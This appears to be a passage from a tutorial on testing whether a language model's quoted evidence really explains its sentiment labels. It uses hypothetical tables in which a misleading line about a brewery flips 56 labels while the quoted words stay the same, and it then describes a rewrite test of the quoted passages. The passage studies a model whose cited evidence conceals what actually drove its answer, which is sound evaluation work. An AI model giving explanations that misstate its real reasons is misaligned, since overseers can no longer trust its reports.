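The researcher checks that each quotation appears word for word in the review and records its length, since F1 depends on it.

| Version | Correct labels | Quotation F1 | Labels that differ from the version with no line |
|---|---|---|---|
| No line | 180 of 200 | 0.60 | – |
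| Neutral line | 178 of 200 | 0.60 | 6 |
| Misleading line | 130 of 200 | 0.58 | 56 |

The quotations have about the same F1 in all three versions. But the misleading line changed 56 labels and the neutral line only 6, so most of the changes come from what the misleading line states rather than from the added text.

Next, the researcher compares the quotations in those 56 reviews. Suppose the model quoted the same words in both versions of 45 of them. For example, it might quote "dark brown with a light tan head" as evidence for "positive" in one version and "negative" in the other. An unchanged quotation can't explain why the label changed. Someone who saw only the quotation and the second label couldn't tell that the line about the brewery had caused the change.

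The model may still use the description when there is no misleading line. To test this, the researcher takes the 180 reviews that the model labelled correctly without the line and rewrites the quoted passages, turning praise into complaint or the reverse, as in the two-way test. If 150 labels change, the model usually depends on the passages it quotes, but a misleading line can override them. If only 20 change, either most of the labels depend on other text in the review, or the quoted passage is one of several that would each be enough to produce the label.
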